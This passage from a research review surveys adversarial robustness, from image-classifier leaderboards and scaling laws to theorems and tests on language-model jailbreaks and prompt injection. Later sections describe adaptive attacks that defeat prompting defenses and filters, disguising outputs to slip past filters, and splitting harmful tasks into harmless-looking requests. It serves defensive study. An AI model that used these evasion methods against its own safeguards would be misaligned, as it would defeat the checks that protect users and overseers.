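| 2022 | 65.79% | WideResNet-A4 | Extra real pictures |
| 2023 | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Each entry is the best from its year, by the publication dates on RobustBench, so 2022 can be lower than 2021. The 2018 entry is the network from Mądry and colleagues. WideResNets are a family of image classifiers, and the two numbers in their names give the depth in layers and the width relative to a basic version. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights.

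### Where the gains came from

Most of the rise in robust accuracy came from using more training images. Adversarial training is prone to a kind of overfitting, described by Huang and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on test images falls during training even though the training loss keeps dropping. More training images help prevent this.

Several developers submitted more than one version of their model, which allows some fairly clean comparisons. The 2020 record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra real pictures, reached 65.87%. The same network trained without those pictures reached 57.14%, and a smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with them reached 62.76%. The extra pictures therefore added almost nine points and the larger network about three.

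Developers then tried training with images made by image generators. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images reached 64.20% robust accuracy, and another trained with 100 million reached 66.10%, nearly matching the record set with real images. By 2023, diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, had improved, and a network of the same design reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. Redesigning the network added only 0.38 points.

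Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of synthetic pictures. They trained the same network repeatedly and changed only the share of synthetic pictures in the mix. With none, it labeled 56.85% of attacked pictures correctly. With 90% synthetic pictures it reached 73.77%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. (They used 40 steps of projected gradient descent for this comparison, which is slightly easier to withstand than AutoAttack.)

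The 2024 record came mainly from scaling up existing methods. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb they use for language models, that is at least a fortieth of what it took to train the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. The result beat the previous record by 2.6 points on pictures 32 pixels wide.

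### The 75.28% entry and later claims

One 2024 entry has a higher AutoAttack score than the leader. It uses the leader's network but adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%. An adaptive attack that combined AutoAttack's improved gradient attacks with a smooth substitute for MeanSparse cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that the network scores without MeanSparse.

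The same thing happened twice more. MeanSparse appeared to raise the 2023 record network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack using the smooth stand-in, by then six years old, cut it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures in 100 categories, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adaptive attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network.

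Wu and colleagues have the best claim to a newer record. Their largest model, a vision transformer, kept 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and classified 95.76% of unaltered images correctly. It has no added step that would obviously mask gradients, but it was not on RobustBench in April 2026, so it hasn't had the same public scrutiny. Its gains also came from scale. A smaller version had 71.31% accuracy under attack. Enlarging the network raised this to 72.17%, while training the smaller version three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The final model was both larger and trained five times as long.

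Some papers report much higher robust accuracy for purification, in which a diffusion model cleans up an image before passing it to the classifier. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists one such defense at 79.10% under AutoAttack but only 48.83% under projected gradient descent. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, and the large difference suggests AutoAttack was failing against the defense.

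Progress hasn't stopped completely. Huang and colleagues improved on the standard recipe by training a classifier's internal signals to resemble those of a diffusion model, although they used smaller networks than the record holders. But no deterministic classifier seems to have exceeded 75.28% robust accuracy, and an adaptive attack lowered that score.

### The slowdown on a logit scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing early and late progress. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while going from 45% to 50% removes fewer than one in ten. The logit scale corrects for this by using the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

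$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each rise of 0.69 doubles that ratio, wherever on the scale it happens. The records for 2018, 2020 and 2024 have logits of −0.24, 0.66 and 1.03, so the yearly rates are

$$\frac{0.66-(-0.24)}{2} = 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.03-0.66}{4} \approx 0.09$$

At the first rate, the ratio of right to wrong answers doubled about every year and a half, while at the second it takes more than seven years to double. Four more years at the first rate would have raised the logit to 2.45, which is 92% robust accuracy. If the 75.28% score had held up, the second rate would be 0.11.

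Carlini showed a plot like this in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said the results available in 2020 had made him fairly optimistic, because on a logit scale they seemed to point to "something like 90% accuracy by now". He then showed the following four years and said, "We plateaued." He may have plotted a series he published elsewhere, as the accepted answer to a test question that asked a language model to extract each year's best defense from an early 2024 copy of RobustBench. That series matches the table above through 2023 but has only 69.71% for 2024, because that year's best models had not yet appeared. His plot may therefore have looked a little flatter than the full record.

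The estimated slowdown depends on which dates one uses. Mądry and colleagues first released their paper in June 2017, and the 2020 record dates from October, so the first stretch took more than three years. That lowers the early rate to 0.27 a year and the projection for late 2024 to about 85%. The later rate stays near 0.1 either way. Progress therefore slowed by a factor of between 2.5 and 5, probably closer to 2.5.

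The later progress was also uneven. The record rose by only 0.03 logits in 2021 and not at all in 2022. Better image generators then helped raise it by 0.21 in 2023, and it rose by another 0.13 in 2024. Those two years added seven points of accuracy, even though progress had appeared to stop in 2022. This still counts as a plateau, because the slowdown has lasted and the leading model loses 20 points of accuracy under attack. At 0.1 logits a year, the record would take about twelve years to reach 90%, roughly where Bartoldson and colleagues expect progress to end.

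### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them only with one another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with undefended models. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the gaps in percentage points.

| Ranking | Best ordinary model | Most robust model | Gap | Average gap, all robust models | Average gap to an ordinary model of similar design |
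|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 99.50% | 93.60% | 5.9 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 99.50% | 95.51% | 4.0 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 96.08% | 75.13% | 21.0 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 91.00% | 78.80% | 12.2 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

On unaltered pictures, the robust CIFAR-10 model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one, a gap of 5.9 points. Part of the gap comes from newer and better designs among the ordinary models, so the numbers are smaller in the last column, which matches models by design. Those numbers are approximate because about half of the matches pair a robust model with a related design instead of the same one. Bunzel also ranks by AutoAttack alone, so the most robust model in every row is a MeanSparse version. This hardly affects the gaps, since MeanSparse changes ordinary accuracy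 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by about a tenth of a point.

Robust models now give up less accuracy on unaltered pictures than they once did. The leading CIFAR-10 model labeled 87.14% of these pictures correctly in 2018 and 93.68% in 2024, even as robust accuracy rose. Models with proven robustness gave up much more of this accuracy. One entry on the CIFAR-10 list is guaranteed to label at least 32.24% of test pictures correctly under any permitted attack, but it labels only 44.73% correctly when nobody attacks it.

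### ImageNet

The best ImageNet model on RobustBench reached 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, with the attacker's changes limited to half the usual size. It too uses MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might lower its accuracy by a few points.

In 2020 Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy at the same limit for the ImageNet network they tested. Robust accuracy rose from there to 62.12% in four years, or 0.36 logits a year, several times the CIFAR-10 rate over the same period. Their network was probably not the best anyone could have built in 2020, but even a starting point of 38% would give 0.24 logits a year.

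Part of the reason is that work on ImageNet started late. Bunzel's yearly figures include no robust ImageNet model from 2021, and developers could later borrow methods already worked out on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also credits larger networks for strong ImageNet results. But the CIFAR-10 curve is not a general law of how fast robustness improves, because the same basic method kept gaining quickly on ImageNet, a harder problem with more room for improvement, while progress on CIFAR-10 was slowing. Language model safeguards are also young, so a few years of rapid gains would not be good evidence that they will avoid a plateau later.

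### What else the curve leaves out

The main curve covers one kind of change to the image, up to one size limit, so a model could climb the leaderboard by getting better at the specific attack used there. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking under three ways of measuring the size of a change, with several limits for each, to find failures that a single setting would miss.

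*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, used weaker attacks than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10%, leaving little to compare. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the attacked images easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution.

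A worst-case score also doesn't measure how common failures are. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's answer stays correct under random changes to its input, and found that adversarial training usually improves this rate as well. The rate may be more useful than a worst-case score for a camera in bad weather.

Researchers may also have moved on to other problems, which would flatten the curve even if this one had not become harder. The publication dates on the CIFAR-10 list allow a rough check: 25 models are from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, four from 2023, ten from 2024 and none since. Some of the drop may only reflect fewer submissions to RobustBench. But the flattest stretch of the curve came before the drop. The 40 models from 2021 and 2022 raised the record by 0.7 points, while the 14 from the next two years raised it by seven. Declining interest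 therefore can't explain why progress slowed in 2021, though it could explain why the list has stood still since 2024.

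## Scaling laws and theorems on the limits of robustness

Researchers have offered several explanations for the slow rise of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2020, and only some of them carry over to language models. Adversarial training needs a great deal of compute as it scales up, the test contains pictures that nobody could label correctly, and several theorems suggest that robustness is inherently hard to learn.

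### The scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's loss falls as its developer uses more resources. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

L is the network's loss on test images, combining its performance with and without an attack. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second as D grows. E' is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite.

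B' and E' depend on the quality of the synthetic training images, measured by FID, a score that is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. For example, the floor is E' = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16, so worse images raise it.

They first fitted A, B, E and the two exponents to 40 training runs, which combined eight network sizes (6 million to 316 million weights) with five training set sizes (5 million to 100 million pictures from their best generator). They then held those constants fixed and fitted the effect of picture quality using three sets of lower-quality pictures. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of pictures that they had left out of the fit.

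The exponents came out small, at α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. For a network the size of their record holder, with 366 million weights and 500 million training samples of the best generator's quality, the formula gives

$$L \approx 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695$$

which converts to about 74% accuracy. The record holder scored 73.71%, although under AutoAttack, which typically gives results about a point lower than the attack used for the fit.

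The floor makes up four fifths of that loss. Halving the other two terms would add only five points of accuracy, and it would take a network 18 times as large and 20 times as many images, or about 370 times as much compute. With images of this quality, accuracy would reach only 84% even with infinite compute. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the maximum accuracy to 90%.

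Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect training images. That computation would take 25,000 of the high-end chips available in 2024 about 3,000 years, and is roughly a billion times what the record-holding model needed.

The ceiling is less certain than the slow progress below it. A second formula that they fitted to more of their runs has a loss floor of 0.52, which puts the ceiling at 87%. They also tried a plain power law with no floor, which predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations. That is lower than the main formula predicts for the same pictures with any amount of compute. The training runs therefore don't establish by themselves that a ceiling exists. All three formulas also describe one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe would have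 different constants.

Language model developers would face the same diminishing returns wherever robustness follows a power law with small exponents, though they can use far more computation than vision researchers did. The 90% figure can't be applied directly to jailbreaks, because part of it seems to come from a flaw in the image test.

### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, and later labeled the original versions. On average, the three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

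If people had labeled all the other test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy under attack would have been 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling from the main formula. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

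Three colleagues are a small sample, and the close match with the formula may be partly luck. Judging by the figures, they also mislabeled more than a tenth of the same pictures before any attack, so some of their errors under attack come from pictures that are hard anyway. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

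Jailbreak tests have a similar problem. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, that many apparent successes on a standard set of harmful requests were answers that did not clearly break the company's policies, and human graders often disagreed about them. A measured jailbreak rate could therefore level off above zero because a sensible person would also answer some of the requests. These ambiguous answers matter more than a blurred picture of a horse in a vision test, though, because they may still help someone do harm.

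### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robustness. They studied two classes of points in d dimensions, each normally distributed around its own center, with the two centers on opposite sides of the origin. At the noise level they chose, a learner can reach 99% accuracy from a single labeled example.

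The task becomes much harder when an attacker can shift every coordinate by ε. Any learning algorithm then needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to ε²√d, apart from constants and a factor of log d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but because the constants are unknown, this isn't a direct estimate of how many more images a developer needs.

The result depends on how the data are distributed. In a second example, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no extra data to be robust, because a small change never moves a value across zero. Rounding failed in the three-pixel example because each value was close to a rounding boundary. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robustness was easier to achieve on them.

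CIFAR-10 behaved more like the first example. An adversarially trained network correctly labeled almost all attacked training pictures but only 47% of attacked test pictures. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a robust network. Later leaderboard gains from synthetic pictures fit this explanation well, though with an exponent of 0.23, adding more helps only weakly after the first few million pictures.

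Language model developers can also generate attacks to train on, but only of kinds they can anticipate. Zaremba and colleagues point out that adversarial training requires knowing which changes an attacker may make. Image robustness tests specify those changes, but nobody can list them in advance for text, so developers lack new kinds of attack more than they lack examples.

### Accuracy against robustness

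More data would not help if the features that make a classifier accurate are the same ones an attacker can easily change. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case where this is provably true. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature equals the label times a tiny number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

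Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction, which is tiny compared with the noise in each feature, the average moves to the other side of zero and accuracy falls below 1%.

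Ignoring the weak features limits accuracy to 95%, but a small attack then has no effect. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both measures. If it makes errors on a share δ of ordinary examples, and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% robust, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% robust.

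This proof assumes that no robust feature is perfectly reliable, and the bound disappears if p is 1. People recognize objects in slightly altered photographs, so real pictures probably contain more reliable robust features than this example does. The trade-off also doesn't seem to be limiting progress at present, since the leading CIFAR-10 models have improved on both ordinary and attacked pictures.

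For a language model, the equivalent drawback is refusing harmless requests. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. Unless the developer knows something else about the user, it has to refuse both or answer both. This trade-off could persist however good the model becomes, but only on topics where harmful and legitimate requests overlap, which is a much narrower problem than the one in the theorem.

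### Room for errors in high dimensions

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) offers a geometric explanation. In a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of errors can be close to almost every point.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture), each coordinate of a random point is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. If a classifier fails only where the first coordinate is more than 3.09 standard deviations above zero, it fails on one point in a thousand. But a typical point is only about 3.09 × 0.018 = 0.056 from an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

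Doubling the distance to 0.11 requires moving the boundary to 6.18 standard deviations, which means reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion. The shape of this error region is the most favorable one for the defender, because errors scattered around the sphere would be closer to most points.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to boundaries of any shape, provided each class takes up enough of the space, and also covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1. These results all assume that the data are widely spread, but real images occupy a small, highly structured part of the space of possible pixel values. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

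Even on the sphere, where small error rates are dangerous, the theorem also allows a classifier to be robust if it makes almost no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect classifier for two concentric spheres from a modest amount of data, although standard neural networks do badly on the same task.

Distance matters much less for jailbreaks, since the attacker may rewrite the whole input. But as in vision, a very low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that an attacker can't find a failure.

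### Randomized smoothing and why text has no equivalent

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee for large image classifiers by taking the most common answer over many noisy copies of a picture. As *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) writes it, the smoothed classifier is

$$G(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[F(x+\delta) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

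where F is the original classifier and σ is the amount of noise. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. No attack can then change the answer if its total size is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

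Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an altered picture overlap heavily with those of the original. In the worst case, an attack of size 0.64 lowers the "cat" share from 90% to 50%, and any smaller attack leaves "cat" in the lead. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

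The guaranteed radius is small compared with the attacks on the leaderboard. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Certifying against that change at the same noise level would require the classifier to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies "cat". More noise enlarges the radius but also makes the picture harder to recognize.

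Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is a third of one brightness step per color value. It was still a large advance, because no other certified defense was then feasible on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary smoothing certifies robustness only in the ℓ2 norm, and that researchers have since generalized the method and proved limits on it.

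A guarantee of this kind covers only changes within a chosen distance, so the attacks that matter have to fall within it. Someone could certify a text filter against any change to three words, but a jailbreaker can write a completely different message. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a request. Voting is also harder because a classifier chooses from a short list of answers, while a chatbot may word its answer in countless ways. A proof about free text would also need a precise definition of the set of harmful conversations, which no one has yet.

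### Model size and computation in language models

Without guarantees, researchers have to measure how robustness changes with scale. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most of their tests, they turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, because success is then easy to judge. Their attackers included one with white-box access and one with black-box access.

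Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On the movie review task, the white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to attack. Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computation, with no sign of a threshold beyond which a model was safe.

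Adversarial training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation to reach the same robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker could alter a slightly different part of the input than in training. When the attacker could alter a very different part, training did not reliably help models of any size.

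Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains longer. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled what the attacker needed, so by this measure attackers have the advantage. If the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a hundredfold increase in training would require only a tenfold increase from the attacker.

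Two complications in this comparison favor the defender. A developer spends compute on training once, while these attackers spent it again on every input, though a universal jailbreak would remove that advantage. Larger models also started from a better position, so if the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. That prediction is extrapolated from models far smaller than today's, tested mainly on two-way classification against known kinds of attack. It is more relevant to the filters around a chatbot than to the chatbot's own refusals.

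### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them write more steps. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this extra computation makes o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, more robust. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In many tests with a clear right answer, the attack success rate fell toward zero as models reasoned longer. This happened on arithmetic problems where the attacker controlled part of the input and wanted a particular wrong answer, and in most tests of prompt injection through web pages. This is unusual because longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, while adversarial training usually lowers it. Making models larger had improved robustness much less.

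An attacker could still win by using more resources. With white-box access and no limits on what it could feed into the model, one attack quickly approached a 100% success rate. Forty human red-teamers, people whom the company asked to break its safeguards, also succeeded at every level of reasoning:

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
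| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed 23 attempts at the highest level, about twice as many as at the lowest. That is a real improvement, but it is still not much work for a determined person. The success rate of reused attacks hardly fell after the third level.

On harmful requests, the case closest to a jailbreak, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but made little difference against an automated attacker that adapted its requests. That attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies and a grader that did not match them. If they are right, clearer policies would help more than longer reasoning.

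Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that one model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, as in OpenAI's adaptive test.

They also found that longer reasoning can hurt if the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

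$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With p at one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one model's score against prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% when they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. The harm depends on the attacker's goal. A secret leaked in the reasoning does harm immediately, while an injected instruction may do none if the final action is still correct. Many companies hide the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover it, and that models may use tools before they finish reasoning.

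Longer reasoning helps less with images. On pictures altered to fool a different model, the longest reasoning reduced the attack success rate against a vision version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input.

They tested this on three models with different amounts of adversarial training, giving a white-box attacker control over the image. They added an instruction telling the model to ignore the text that the attacker wanted it to repeat. The instruction didn't protect the model with no adversarial training and made almost no difference to the one with a moderate amount. For the most robust model, it raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, so the attack was much further from succeeding.

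If this explanation is right, reasoning multiplies the robustness that training provides but can't replace it. Language models that accept images may then become robust to image attacks as slowly as vision models have. Text-only attacks could be easier to resist, because a model can usually read the attacker's words correctly even when it responds badly to them.

### Theorems about prompting

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behavior that a model still has a nonzero chance of producing. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

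$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone writes a prompt. A prompt changes these weights. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad source makes the model continue more as that source would, and β measures how strongly an average sentence does so. A prompt that brings the model's behavior within ε of the bad source's needs at most about

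$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models that log(1/α) may lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4.7 sentences, even though the bad source starts with a weight of only one in 500 million. Making that weight a thousand times smaller adds just 1.4 sentences.

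This is the closest any of the theorems comes to predicting a plateau. Refusal training could make bad behavior far rarer in ordinary use while making attacks only slightly longer, or even shorter. In the experiments, β was about five times as large in a model trained with human feedback as in the same model before that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training separates good and bad behavior more sharply.

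The theorem assumes that the bad source exists as a distinct part of the model, that it keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and that the two sources stay distinguishable sentence after sentence. If training removes the behavior completely, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. If such a mixture doesn't describe the model well, the length formula doesn't apply either. The researchers could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a specially trained model as a stand-in for the bad one.

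The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside the model. A limit on prompt length could block the attack, and a filter might detect several sentences of obviously bad text. Knowing that a short prompt exists doesn't give a black-box attacker a way to find it.

### Theorems about filters

Filters also have theoretical limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property. A filter therefore can't perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones.

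The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but real outputs have a maximum length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard*, work out how a length limit changes the result. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts break the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors. With a fixed maximum length, there are only finitely many texts, so a perfect filter exists in principle for any fixed list of forbidden ones, although it could be far too large to build. Their result also sets no minimum on the average error rate, so a filter with infinitely many possible errors could still make one only once in a billion uses.

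Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that works for short outputs. Suppose a user and a model can use any reversible method of disguising text, and the filter has no information about which method is in use. Any harmless-looking output could then be a disguised harmful one, so a filter that must catch every disguised version has to block everything or nothing.

This argument assumes the model can apply any disguise accurately, which the models of 2023 often could not do. The assumption becomes more realistic as models become more capable, so greater capability could make this kind of filter less effective. The argument fails if the filter can identify the disguise, for example by also reading the user's request. A developer can also block any output that the filter can't interpret, though this makes the model less useful to legitimate users.

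In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that check the request but run much faster than the model they protect. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. If such puzzles are secure, then for some models a harmful request can look exactly like an innocent one to any filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle.

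The gap in computing power is realistic, because companies want filters that cost less to run than the main model. But the model in the proof is unrealistic. Ball and colleagues admit that it behaves in a contrived way, and their theorem shows only that such models exist. The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. It also may not apply to a filter that can read the model's internal signals, which is why they argue against relying on filters that treat the model as a black box.

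None of these results rules out safeguards that make misuse rare or expensive. Glukhov and colleagues conclude from their theorems that developers should treat harmful outputs as a computer security problem, by controlling who gets access and monitoring what users do. An attacker can break a harmful task into requests that are each harmless on their own, and no filter that judges one answer at a time can reliably detect that. A developer who monitors an account over many requests at least has a chance to notice the pattern.

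## Re-evaluations of published language model defenses

The theorems don't rule out safeguards that work in practice, so testing published defenses against attacks is more informative. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of them in the closest equivalent to the vision re-evaluations. Most of the team worked at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and it included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the vision defenses. USENIX Security 2026 accepted their paper.

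### Four ways to search for an attack

All of the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, the defended system responds, and the attacker uses a score for that response to choose the next input. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient search uses the model's gradients to decide which words to change. They found it unreliable on text and tried it on only one defense.
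- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. For each test case, this attacker had 32 sessions of five tries, and training adjusted its weights toward whatever scored best.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, for up to 800 queries per test case.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

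Each defense was tested with the methods that seemed most likely to work against it, and the attacker's access varied with the method. The reinforcement learning attacker was given the section of each paper that explains how the defense works, and its score was based partly on the target model's word probabilities. Against filters, the search attacker had access to the filter's confidence. The contestants could watch the target's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

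Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads material that an attacker may have altered. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The "fixed attack" is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defense | Type | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
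|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A defense that did nothing would therefore have appeared to give perfect protection if tested on this model with the fixed attack.

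### Prompting defenses

Prompting defenses add markers or instructions to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model still follows it. Against these defenses, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for their search.

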